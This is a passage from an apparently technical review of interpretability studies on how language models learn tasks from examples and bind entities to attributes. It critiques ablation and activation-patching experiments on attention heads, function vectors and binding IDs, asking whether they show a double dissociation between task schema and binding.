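The calculation should be done separately for each dataset. Four of the seven have two labels, two have three, and one has six, so a random guess among the labels would be correct between 17% and 50% of the time, depending on the dataset. If most of the valid answers that remain after the heads are removed came from the six-label dataset, accuracy among them could look poor even with the mapping intact. The remaining valid answers may also come from unusually easy prompts.

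Comparing only the labels' scores on every prompt would be a better test than using the model's top answer. If "positive" still outscores "negative" on favourable reviews after the recognition heads are removed, the model can still learn the mapping, even when it answers with an irrelevant word. The order of the layers makes this fairly likely, since removing heads around layer 26 can't change what heads around layer 17 have already added to the residual stream.

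Yang and colleagues came close to testing for a double dissociation when they removed the top three heads of each kind in every layer. Without the learning heads, the gap between right and wrong labels collapsed. Without the recognition heads, the residual stream no longer turned towards the label space. Removing three random heads per layer had almost no effect. A double dissociation would also require the gap between labels to remain without the recognition heads.

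### Scrambled text and new labels

In another test, Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts but left the labels alone, so there was no mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads then barely mattered, while removing the recognition heads still badly hurt performance. They take this as evidence that the two kinds of head are independent. But accuracy was already low in this test, so any heads that help pick the right label would have looked unimportant. The result for the recognition heads is more useful, because it shows that the model needs them even when there is no mapping to learn.

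Yang and colleagues then kept the texts and replaced the labels with digits, so that "negative" became "0" and "positive" became "1". Removing the learning heads hurt performance about as much as before. With the original labels, a head that favours "positive" for a good review might just be applying associations the model had already learned about sentiment, which Pan and colleagues would not call task learning. Digits make this less likely but don't rule it out, because Yang and colleagues always used "0" for negative reviews, and the model may already associate the two. Pan and colleagues had avoided this bias by redrawing the digits for every prompt.

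Removing the recognition heads had little effect when the answer labels were changed to digits. Yang and colleagues expected this because the labels had changed, but the result is hard to reconcile with their claim that recognition heads are a general mechanism that works across tasks. A general mechanism for finding the possible answers should also find "0" and "1".

There is real evidence that the heads are at least partly general:

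- On the three Llama models, removing recognition heads chosen on film reviews cut accuracy and valid labels to near zero on two datasets whose labels include "true" and "false". The effect was weaker on two others, and weaker overall in the Qwen models.
- Heads chosen with "positive" and "negative" still mattered when the labels became "favourable" and "unfavourable".
- In prompts such as "France, big → Paris, small", which combine capitals with antonyms, the recognition scores for the two parts had a rank correlation of 0.84 across heads, compared with 0.30 for the learning scores.

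The simplest explanation of these results is that the heads promote many kinds of answer word but not digits, for which the model relies on other heads. One could test this by scoring the heads again on prompts with digit labels and checking whether the same ones score highest.

Yang and colleagues also swapped the labels, so that good reviews were labelled "negative". Removing the learning heads then raised accuracy. The interpretation depends on whether accuracy was scored against the original or the swapped labels. If the original labels counted as correct, the heads had been applying the swapped mapping from the demonstrations, as learning heads should. If the swapped labels counted as correct, the heads had been applying the model's prior knowledge against the demonstrations, which is nearly the opposite.

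### Does the scoring produce the separation?

With two labels, the recognition score is the length of the head's output within the label space, and the learning score depends only on the output's direction there. Length and direction can vary independently, so the low correlation between the two rankings is only weak evidence about how the model works. Dividing by $R$ also lets a head with a tiny output rank at the top for learning. If head B's output were a hundred times smaller, it would widen the gap between the labels by only 0.007, but its learning score would still be 1.4.

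The recognition score has the opposite problem, because Yang and colleagues don't divide it by the length of the head's output. A head with a very large output will tend to have a large component in almost any label space, whether the labels are capitals or adjectives, so some of the 0.84 correlation between tasks may reflect the size of the heads' outputs. The paper's mathematical argument for the score relies on the ratio of the label-space component to the whole output, so ranking the heads by that ratio would be an easy check.

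An older scoring rule ranks learning heads by how much they raise the right label, without subtracting how much they raise the wrong ones. It would rank head A, which adds 3 to the right label, above head B, which adds 0.4. When Yang and colleagues removed the heads selected by this rule, the model was not reduced to guessing among the labels, and those heads overlapped heavily with the recognition heads. They reasonably conclude that the older rule selects the wrong heads. But this result also means that the separation appears only when one looks for heads that favour the right label and add little else to the label space.

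The ablations still provide some evidence, since the rule used to score heads doesn't determine how a model behaves without 30 of them. They would provide stronger evidence if the outcomes were less closely related to the selection criteria. Removing the heads that write the most into the label space should, almost by arithmetic, make label words less likely.

### Adding outputs instead of removing them

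Yang and colleagues also steered the models by averaging each selected head's output over 50 prompts with demonstrations, summing the averages, and inserting the resulting vector halfway through the network on prompts without demonstrations. On the classification datasets, vectors from recognition heads restored accuracy to roughly the level the model reaches with demonstrations, while vectors from learning heads helped much less. The learning vectors did better when the task was to write a positive or negative film review of up to 30 words, and also on book reviews, where the prompts asked for sentiments such as "captivating" or "anticlimactic".

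This looks like a crossover, in which each vector works better on a different task. The pattern held in several models but not all. In the two Qwen models, learning vectors matched recognition vectors on classification, and in Yi-34B, steering made the film reviews worse.

Even where the reversal holds, it isn't a double dissociation, because Yang and colleagues chose new heads for the review task. The learning vector that does better on reviews is therefore not the one that does worse on classification. This is a serious problem because learning heads, they report, vary widely across datasets.

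Averaging also puts the learning vectors at a disadvantage in classification. If head B outputs $(0.4, -0.3, 2)$ for a favourable review and $(-0.3, 0.4, 2)$ for an unfavourable one, its average over equal numbers of both is $(0.05, 0.05, 2)$, and the part that distinguished the labels cancels out. Even without this cancellation, the vector couldn't indicate which label is correct for a particular query, because the same vector goes into every query.

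It is also unclear whether the review task measures learning. A language model rated each text on whether it was a film review and whether it expressed the right sentiment. Without steering, one model answered the request with a list of questions about the purpose of the review. With the learning vector, it wrote that the film was very entertaining, which is an improvement in recognising the task. The recognition vectors came from heads that promote the words "positive" and "negative", which are the right answers in sentiment classification but of little use in a review.

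### Copying tokens and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern much closer to the classic neuropsychological one. It builds on the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. If a text contains "Tim Smith" and later "Tim", an induction head makes "Smith" a more likely next token.

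Feucht and colleagues distinguish these token induction heads from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word's meaning. They borrow the idea from research on reading, where one route turns letters into sounds and another goes straight to meaning. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", which suggests he could still access the words' meanings but not their letters.

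To find the heads, they patched each head's output from a prompt with a repeated sequence into one where the repetition was broken. Token heads are those that most raise the probability of the next random token. Concept heads are those that raise the probability of a later part of a word the model has not yet begun to write, such as "ax" in "waxwing". They then replaced the outputs of the top heads with averages and gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms, with 1,024 prompts per task. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

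| Heads removed | Copying nonsense tokens | Translation, synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | Fails | Spared |
| Concept induction heads | Spared | Impaired |

Neither score limits the other, because a model can translate a word without being able to copy nonsense, or copy nonsense without being able to translate a word. Removing each set of heads does more damage to a different task, so this is a double dissociation with crossover. Copying lists of English words survived both ablations, as expected if either route is enough for that task. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence instead of copying it, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a four-line Python snippet as an equivalent single line.

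The selection of heads is also less circular than in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because Feucht and colleagues chose the concept heads for their role in copying names and other multi-part terms, then tested them on translation.

The separation was less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing the concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, removing the token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia because it trained on fewer tokens (0.3 trillion, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others). Even in Llama-2-7b, the separation was weaker for single-token words.

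Both routes concern what the model copies, so this dissociation doesn't correspond to schema and binding. Another of their experiments comes closer by comparing concept heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs help determine which task the model performs. The donor and recipient prompts are both translation tasks, but they have different words and target languages, so a patch meant to change the word could change the language instead, or vice versa.

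Patching concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one made Llama-2-7b answer with the first prompt's word, translated into Chinese. Patching function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one kept the meaning of the second prompt's word but changed the output language from Russian to English.

Those two successes come from different pairs of prompts. Patching function-vector heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt into the Japanese-to-Chinese one did not switch the output to Italian. Concept patching was least effective on the pair where function-vector patching worked best. So on each of the two pairs tested for function-vector heads, one of the two kinds of patching was weak. A model trained mostly on English might also drift into English whenever a patch weakens the instruction to write Russian, so a switch into Italian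 or Chinese would be better evidence that the patch carries the language.

In both Llama models, the highest-scoring concept head is also the highest-scoring function-vector head, by a large margin. Removing function-vector heads damaged translation, just as removing concept heads did. Translation requires both the word and the language, so ablation gives the same low score whichever is missing. Patching can distinguish the two because the output shows whether the word or the language changed.

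This also isn't binding in the strict sense, because the word to translate is in the query and the model doesn't have to retrieve something the prompt paired with that word. At most, the experiment separates the type of task from the content it applies to. It doesn't show how the model links Tim with tennis.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads drive in-context learning. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) seemed to confirm this in larger models. Removing a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to near chance.

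In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) suspected that something else was responsible. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored induction heads by how strongly each head attends to the earlier copy of the next token in a repeated random sequence. To score function-vector heads, they shuffled the labels in the demonstrations and measured how much inserting a head's average output from intact prompts restored the right answer.

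The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing induction heads could therefore reduce performance only because some of them also carry task information.

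Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations in each prompt. Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads hurt most. They then repeated the experiment but left the top 2% of the other kind in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt performance about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still caused large losses. In the smallest model, the two kinds had similar effects when removed.

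Function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from demonstrations, but induction heads matter more for using a long text. Yin and Steinhardt estimated how much models benefit from a longer context by comparing how well they predict the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function-vector heads did.

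This result is a crossover, and the same ablations produce both halves of it. The experiment also controls for heads that both recognise the task and learn its mapping, which many earlier experiments did not. But the gap on the long-text measure shrank as model size increased, so the crossover may be weak or absent in larger models.

Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion about induction heads. In their experiments, removing these heads did nearly as much harm as removing recognition heads. They cite Yin and Steinhardt as finding a strong overlap between induction and function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found correlated scores with little overlap among the top-scoring heads. Yang and colleagues also define an induction head differently, as one that attends to the demonstrations' labels from the end of the prompt, whether or not it would continue a random sequence. Such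 a head is well placed to promote those labels, so it's not surprising that it resembles a recognition head.

Heads that are distinct in a finished model may have a common origin. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. They also found that many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but found no head that changed in the other direction.

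Four of the 19 tasks test binding, but the main conclusions are based on an average over all 19. Even a separate accuracy score for those four would not distinguish answers that name the wrong kind of thing from answers that name the right kind but the wrong partner, because both lower accuracy. Sorting the errors into those two types would show whether removing function-vector heads leaves binding intact.

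## Do other experiments find one task mechanism and one binding mechanism?

Several groups have studied either task schema or variable binding in more depth than Kim did, and they mostly find more than one mechanism or stage. This matters because a dissociation between two functions presupposes that each has a single mechanism. If a model has three ways of retrieving Tim's sport, an intervention that disables one of them may spare binding in one prompt and destroy it in another. If information about the task passes through several stages before the answer, whether it looks separate from binding may depend on where the experimenter interrupts it.

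### Function vectors

Two papers reported that a single vector can make a model perform a task without any demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) described in-context learning as a kind of compression, in which the model turns the demonstrations into one "task vector" and its answer then depends only on that vector and the query. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced a similar vector to particular attention heads.

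Todd and colleagues began by averaging the residual stream at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate antonyms. They added the average at the same position in a prompt that contained only a query word. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, doing this at layer 12 produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then looked for the heads responsible, using the scoring method that Yin and Steinhardt later adopted. If $\bar{a}_j^t$ is the average output of head $j$ on prompts for task $t$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of heads with the highest scores, the function vector is

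$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_j^t$$

They used only 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, such as translating into French and naming a country's capital, when they added the vector about a third of the way through the network. They counted only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
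|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, query only | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, demonstrations with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, query only | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, demonstrations with shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

A function vector specifies more than a task schema in Kim's sense. When GPT-J read a sentence that introduced a synonym for a word, it gave the antonym 2.4% of the time, and adding the antonym vector raised this to 52.7%. Giving a synonym and giving an antonym both fit the schema "word to word", but the vector distinguishes them. Todd and colleagues also found that the vectors often encode which words are likely answers, but this information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector.

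The vector had much less effect when the researchers added it in late layers. They infer that it triggers later computation that produces the answer, rather than containing the answer itself. None of the six tasks requires binding, because the model gets each answer from its training or by transforming the query word.

The set of heads that carries a task isn't unique, either. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task departs from their usual output, whereas the older ranking uses their effect on the answer. On language tasks, the two rankings shared only two of ten heads, yet both sets produced vectors that transferred the tasks to some extent (scores of 0.27 to 0.40). Ablating one set of function-vector heads may therefore leave another workable set in place.

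### The demonstrations' output tokens

The 2026 paper *Single-Position Intervention Fails* found that no patch at a single position in Llama-3.2-3B transferred a task, even where classifiers could identify the task perfectly. This seems to contradict the results above, but the paper tested only three positions: the last token of the demonstrations, a separator, and the first token of the query word. It did not test the last token of the prompt, where Todd and colleagues added their vectors.

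The paper suggests that function vectors succeed because averaging over prompts captures information spread across many tokens. But its single-position patches were also averaged, over ten prompts, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. The choice of position is a more likely reason. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective task vectors and function vectors tend to appear only at certain colons in the prompt, such as the last one before the answer.

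Patching all the demonstration tokens at layer 8 of 28 did transfer a task, with a 96% success rate on one pair of tasks. The donor prompts capitalise a word ("cat" becomes "CAT") and the recipient prompts repeat it ("cat cat"). Patching only the demonstrations' output tokens gave 94%, and patching only the inputs gave 0%. Transfer was 15% at layer 4, peaked at layer 8, and fell to 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16, presumably because the information needed from the demonstrations had already reached the later tokens by then.

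Transfer for this pair was close to the highest of any pair. The paper reports an average of 16.7% over all 56 pairs of tasks, but the values in its full table average 12.3%. Only seven pairs reached 50%, and transfer between sentiment classification and antonyms was close to zero.

Transfer also had a sharp threshold. Replacing one to seven of the roughly 19 output tokens produced almost no transfer, replacing ten produced 10%, and replacing all of them produced 90%. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* concludes that each position contributes necessary information. A simpler explanation is that every unpatched token still demonstrates the original task. With half the demonstrations intact, the model has evidence for both tasks and may still perform the original one, even if each token carries the same information.

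It also concludes that the query position is necessary for the task, because noise at the first query token in layers 0 to 14 lowered accuracy by 53% to 100%. But that token also contains the word the model has to capitalise or repeat, and destroying the word would lower accuracy even if the task information were intact.

The paper proposes that the patch transfers a template for the format of the answer. Capitalising a word transferred at 0% to a version of the task that ends with a full stop, and counting letters with a digit ("5") transferred at 0% to counting them with a word ("five"). Sentiment classification with "positive" and "negative" transferred at 95% to 100% to and from a version with "good" and "bad". The paper takes this as evidence that the template is abstract and separate from the label words. However, it defines transfer as giving the correct answer for the donor's task.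 By that definition, prompts that demonstrated "good" and "bad" produced "positive" and "negative" after patching, so the label words did transfer. This means the patch carried the set of possible answers, which is closer to task recognition than to an abstract type of task.

### From the demonstrations to the last token

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced the route between these two locations in Gemma-2 2B by cutting connections between positions in the prompt. To cut the connection from "France" to "Paris", for example, they replaced what attention at "Paris" reads from "France" with values from a prompt of random words. They looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved accuracy when they cut the rest, on five tasks: copying, capitalisation, present to past tense, country to capital, and person to sport.

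In the simplest candidate mechanism, each demonstration's output attends to its own input, and the last token attends to all those outputs and the query. This kept at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on the capitalisation task and on the capitals task. Adding connections from one demonstration to later ones raised this to at least 90% on every task with ten demonstrations. Bakalova and colleagues therefore propose that each demonstration's representation first picks up information from earlier demonstrations, in the lower half of the network, and that attention heads in the middle and upper layers then gather the results at the last token.

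Most of the function-vector heads they identified take part in the gathering step. This reconciles the other two sets of results, since information about the task is first spread over the demonstrations' outputs and later gathered in one place. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the compatible conjecture that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it.

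Bakalova and colleagues tested what the gathering connections carry by feeding them activations from demonstrations with the right types but the wrong pairs, such as "France → London" and "Canada → Beijing". Accuracy collapsed on four of the tasks, so the connections carry the relation itself and not only the types, such as "country to city". On the person-to-sport task, however, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy.

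The exception is the kind of task that Kim used to illustrate a schema, and it is good evidence that a model can extract the types of input and output without the pairing. But the query names a new person, whose sport the model must recall from training. The model never needed the demonstrations' pairs, perhaps because a famous athlete usually has only one sport, so the types are enough to determine the relation. On the other four tasks, the same connections carry both type and relation, so patching those connections whole would change both.

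The gathering step also seems unsuited to binding. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the signals that determine where its attention goes with signals from other valid prompts, accuracy barely changed, so the last token did not favour demonstrations that resembled the query. Attention has to favour such demonstrations to answer "Tim →" from an earlier "Tim → tennis". The same heads may still select by similarity in prompts that require it, since none of the five tasks did.

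Even the relation depends on more than what each demonstration shows on its own. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same present and past forms, so "put → put" could demonstrate either the past tense or copying. When seven of ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the full model was still 95% accurate, but the simplest set of connections reached only 56%. Replacing the activations of the three unambiguous examples with ones from a prompt in which every example was unambiguous made accuracy fall drastically, even though the replacements demonstrated the right task. The model must therefore represent an unambiguous example differently when ambiguous ones surround it.

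### Different layers for different stages

These studies locate the task in the early or middle layers of the network, whereas Kim's schema patch and the recognition heads of Yang and colleagues are in late layers.

| Study and model | Position | Layers | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Llama-3.2-3B | Demonstration outputs | 8 of 28 | Correct answers for the donor's task |
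| Todd and colleagues, GPT-J | Last token | 9 of 28 | Correct answers to new queries |
| Bakalova and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B | Demonstration outputs, then last token | Lower half, then middle and upper | Accuracy with only some connections intact |
| Kim, OPT-1.3B | Last token | 18 to 23 of 24 | A shift towards another kind of answer |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama3-8B | Last token | About 26 of 32 | How much a head writes in the direction of the labels |

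The locations would conflict only if all the experimenters were looking for the same thing. A model could collect evidence about the task at the demonstrations' outputs, combine it at the last token in the middle layers, and use it in the late layers to make certain words more likely. Patching at any of these stages could change the type of answer, so each experimenter could reasonably report having found the schema.

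The stages also differ in content. The function vector includes the relation between input and output, since it makes the model name the capital and not just any city. The late stage can make food words more likely without including any relation, so it may look separate from binding simply because it contains less information.

### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, the starting point for binding, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told LLaMA-30b that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model attaches an abstract tag, called a binding ID, to each item. Alice and France would share one tag, Bob and Thailand would share another, and the model would answer by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's.

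Their experiments tested this in steps.

1. They replaced the activations at one country with those from the same place in another prompt. If the donor's first country was Italy, the model now put Alice in Rome and left Bob in Bangkok. The activations at the country's token therefore contain both the country and whatever links it to the first person.
2. They changed the model's position signals so that the two countries' activations appeared to swap places. If order alone determined the pairs, the answers would have swapped too. They hardly changed, apart from a general drift towards whichever country came later.
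3. They averaged the activations at the second country over 500 prompts and subtracted the average at the first country. The countries vary from prompt to prompt and so average out, which leaves the difference between the two tags.
4. They added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the tags without touching the countries. They did the same for the names.

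| Tags exchanged | Accuracy when asked about Alice | Accuracy when asked about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging the tags on both names and countries made the tags match again, and accuracy recovered as predicted. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or more. A model that had only lost track of the pairs would have scored about 50%, so the near-zero scores mean that the model systematically gave Alice's country to Bob and Bob's to Alice.

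However, the scoring compares only the countries in the prompt. If swapping the tags had also made the model prefer the name of a food to any city, accuracy would have been the same. These results therefore fill in one cell of the double dissociation table. They show how a binding intervention affects the pairing, but not how it affects the type of answer.

Another experiment by Feng and Steinhardt is relevant to whether the tags depend on the task. With three people and three countries, they erased the tags and then inserted tag differences measured on other tasks.

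| Source of the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| All names listed before all countries | 87% |
| Fruits | 80% |
| Coloured shapes | 71% |
| Biographies | 47% |
| No tags | 30% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

The 71% accuracy is well above the 33% expected by chance, so tags from a task about coloured shapes can link people to countries. That would be hard to explain if a tag also specified the type of task. This is some of the best available evidence that binding information can be separate from the schema, but the drop from 88% to 71% means that binding may still depend partly on the schema. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task on which the model uses a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

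### Three ways to retrieve a partner

The binding ID experiments used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 and found that the models combined position in the list with the two other routes already mentioned, retrieval by name and retrieval by a direct pointer. They call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. They could tell them apart because they built each pair of prompts so that every route led to a different answer:

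- The recipient says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves.
- The donor says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves.

They then patched the residual stream at the last token from the donor into the recipient, just before the model retrieves its answer.

| What the patch carries | Recipient's answer |
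|---|---|
| Position: the second person listed | Jam |
| Name: Ann | Ale |
| Direct pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tea |

With 20 pairs, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others were neighbours of the item in the right position. There the model relied more on the name or the direct pointer, depending on word order. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can take in information about "Tim" but not the reverse, because a token can't attend to later ones. A question about who loves tea therefore needs a direct pointer to "Tim".

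Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in an equation for the score of the item in the $i$-th group:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three routes select. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each of the other terms raises a single item. The equation was fitted to one Gemma 2 model and matched the model's distribution over the items with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A version in which position alone picks out one item scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely.

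Removing one term at a time gave these similarities, for groups of three items:

| Term removed | Question asks for the first item in a group | Question asks for the last item in a group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Lexical | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Reflexive | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Positional | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The lexical and reflexive rows cross over, as the two patients do in a double dissociation. This suggests that two interventions could dissociate one form of binding from another, although it isn't a double dissociation of the model's parts, because the removals were from a fitted equation and not from the network. An experiment that separates schema from "binding" may therefore have separated schema from only one of the binding routes.

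The balance also changes with text length. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical route weakened and the positional one became more influential but less precise. They found the same mixture of routes in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but ran all ten binding tasks on only two of the models.

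### Rules and the tokens that fill them

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), describes the experiment that comes closest in this research to a designed double dissociation. (This is a different Yang from the one who studied recognition and learning heads.) The researchers gave Llama3-70B sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After two complete examples, the model had to finish a third, and it was right 95% of the time.

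They propose that three types of attention head do this in turn. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens within an example and represent each by its role, A or B. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict which role comes next. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token with that role in the unfinished example.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues used two kinds of donor to separate roles from tokens. The words in this table are invented, and the real prompts had two complete examples.

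| Prompt | Complete example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | cat dog cat | sun map | sun |
| Donor with a different rule | dog cat cat | map sun | sun |
| Donor with the same rule and swapped tokens | cat dog cat | map sun | map |

The donor with a different rule has the same answer as the recipient, so copying its finished answer would change nothing. But if a patch carries the rule ABB, or the role B, into the recipient, the model should answer "map". The complete examples also end with the same token, "cat", so a patch at that token can't work by changing the word. With the other donor, the answer has role A in both prompts, so carrying over the role changes nothing, while carrying over the token gives "map".

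Patches from the rule donor had an effect at the last token of each complete example in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. Patches from the token donor had an effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. Yang, Campbell and colleagues tried both donors throughout the network, so a site that carried both rule and token information would have responded to both. This is better than using a different donor for each patch and reporting only the effect that donor was chosen to produce. They describe the design as allowing a double dissociation between abstract variables and tokens, and the separation by layer fits that description.

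This doesn't dissociate schema from binding, though, because every answer is an arbitrary token, so no patch could change the kind of answer. Binding also involves more than one stage in this task, since the early heads link a token to its role and the late heads go from a role back to a token. A patch on the late heads could also work by copying the finished answer, since the token donor's own answer is "map".

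### How training affects the mechanism

To study where such mechanisms come from, Li and Webb trained small transformers on the ABA and ABB patterns, with one complete example per prompt. Using donor prompts that changed the rule but kept the example's last token, they found three heads in the first layer that behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the residual stream at the end of the prompt gradually rotated from representing the roles to representing the answer. Two networks can therefore solve nearly the same task with mechanisms that share only the first step.

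Their main measure was a flip rate. They calculated the average activation at the last token of the example under each rule, subtracted one average and added the other at every layer, and counted how often the model switched to the answer that the other rule requires. The rate depended heavily on the training data:

- With 200 different training examples it was close to 0%, and from 100,000 it was 100%.
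- With a vocabulary of 50 tokens it was 0%, with 100 tokens 5%, and from 500 tokens close to 100%.
- With 100 tokens but ten rules in place of two, it was 95%.

In another test, some tokens appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B. As the share of such tokens rose from 0% to 100%, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly 0%, while accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum. These models could presumably rely on which tokens usually fill each role. With a small vocabulary, they failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has a separate rule for an experimenter to patch.

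A model's method can also change during training. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still 0%, and the flip rate took about 6.5 times as many training steps to rise. A dissociation found in the final model might therefore be absent from an earlier checkpoint with the same accuracy.

Li and Webb then tested a network without attention. This plain multilayer perceptron, which receives the whole sequence at once, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, and its rate fell in the same way when tokens had fixed roles. A high flip rate is therefore evidence that a network has a rule that an intervention can change, but not that attention heads implement the rule. In the perceptron, it also doesn't show that the rule is at a particular token, because the network has no separate stream for each position and Li and Webb had to add the intervention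 vector to the entire hidden state.

A separate task tested binding with sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct answer is "tall" and the pairs change every time. Li and Webb took the activation at the query, subtracted the average for questions about the first pair, and added the average for questions about the second. When they tested this on new names, the answer switched to the other person's attribute 100% of the time, in both transformers and perceptrons.

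This task adds evidence that binding itself has stages. In one test, the donor and recipient listed the pairs in opposite orders, which changed the queried person's place in the list but not the right answer. Patching between them mainly affected the output through two heads in the transformer's first layer. In the other test, the attributes switched places but the names did not, which changed the right answer. The effect of patching was then spread over the third to seventh layers. This suggests that a model can find the right pair in one part of the network and fetch the attribute in another.

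Fixed roles lowered the flip rate here too, from 100% to 44%. This could matter for schema and binding experiments, because in ordinary language "Tim" is always a name and "tennis" is always a sport. But Li and Webb measured flips in their bias experiments on prompts that reversed the roles. If that includes the binding task, the 44% comes from prompts that put attributes where names belong, and is weak evidence about prompts where each word keeps its usual role.

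Li and Webb also trained separate networks for the two tasks. The experiments show that varied data encourages both a rule and binding IDs, but they can't show whether one network that needs both would keep them separate.

### What a schema and binding experiment must specify

In a fair test, both patches need to act before the model retrieves the answer, because task information and binding each take different forms at different stages. Task information can be evidence spread over the demonstrations, a function vector at the last token, or, near the output, a preference for certain words. Binding can be a tag on a listed item, a pointer at the query position, or a word the model has already retrieved. If the experimenter patches the schema in the last layers, after the model has retrieved "tennis", the patch comes too late to disturb the pointer to Tim's sport, even if a single mechanism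 computed both the schema and the pointer earlier.

A single token position can carry both the task and a binding tag. In a prompt that begins "Tim → tennis", the token "tennis" is both a demonstration output, where *Single-Position Intervention Fails* locates the task, and a listed item, where Feng and Steinhardt locate the binding tag. Replacing the whole activation there would change both. To avoid this, the experimenter can either exchange only the tags, using average differences, or keep the facts about Tim and Anna separate from the demonstrations, as in the design with a sport and a food for each person.

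Finally, the experimenter has to specify which retrieval route the binding patch is meant to change. A prompt about two people has only a first and a last pair, which is where models rely most on position, so success there may not extend to the middle of a longer list. The donor also has to make the routes distinguishable. If it only gives Tim a new sport and keeps him in the same place, his position and his name both retrieve the recipient's own answer, "tennis". A direct pointer to the new sport retrieves nothing unless the recipient mentions that sport too. The patch can then change the answer only by carrying over the answer word itself. Donors like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid this problem because they have at least four pairs and a different answer for each route. They would also show whether a schema patch that spares one route disrupts another.

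## Can a network without separate modules produce a double dissociation?

A network without separate modules can produce a double dissociation. Several psychologists showed this in the early 1990s by damaging artificial neural networks and testing what the networks could still do. The networks were tiny by today's standards, and many of them simulated reading. Some of the ways in which they dissociate could also occur in a language model, so anyone who finds a double dissociation between schema and binding has to consider them. Others depend on features that language models lack.

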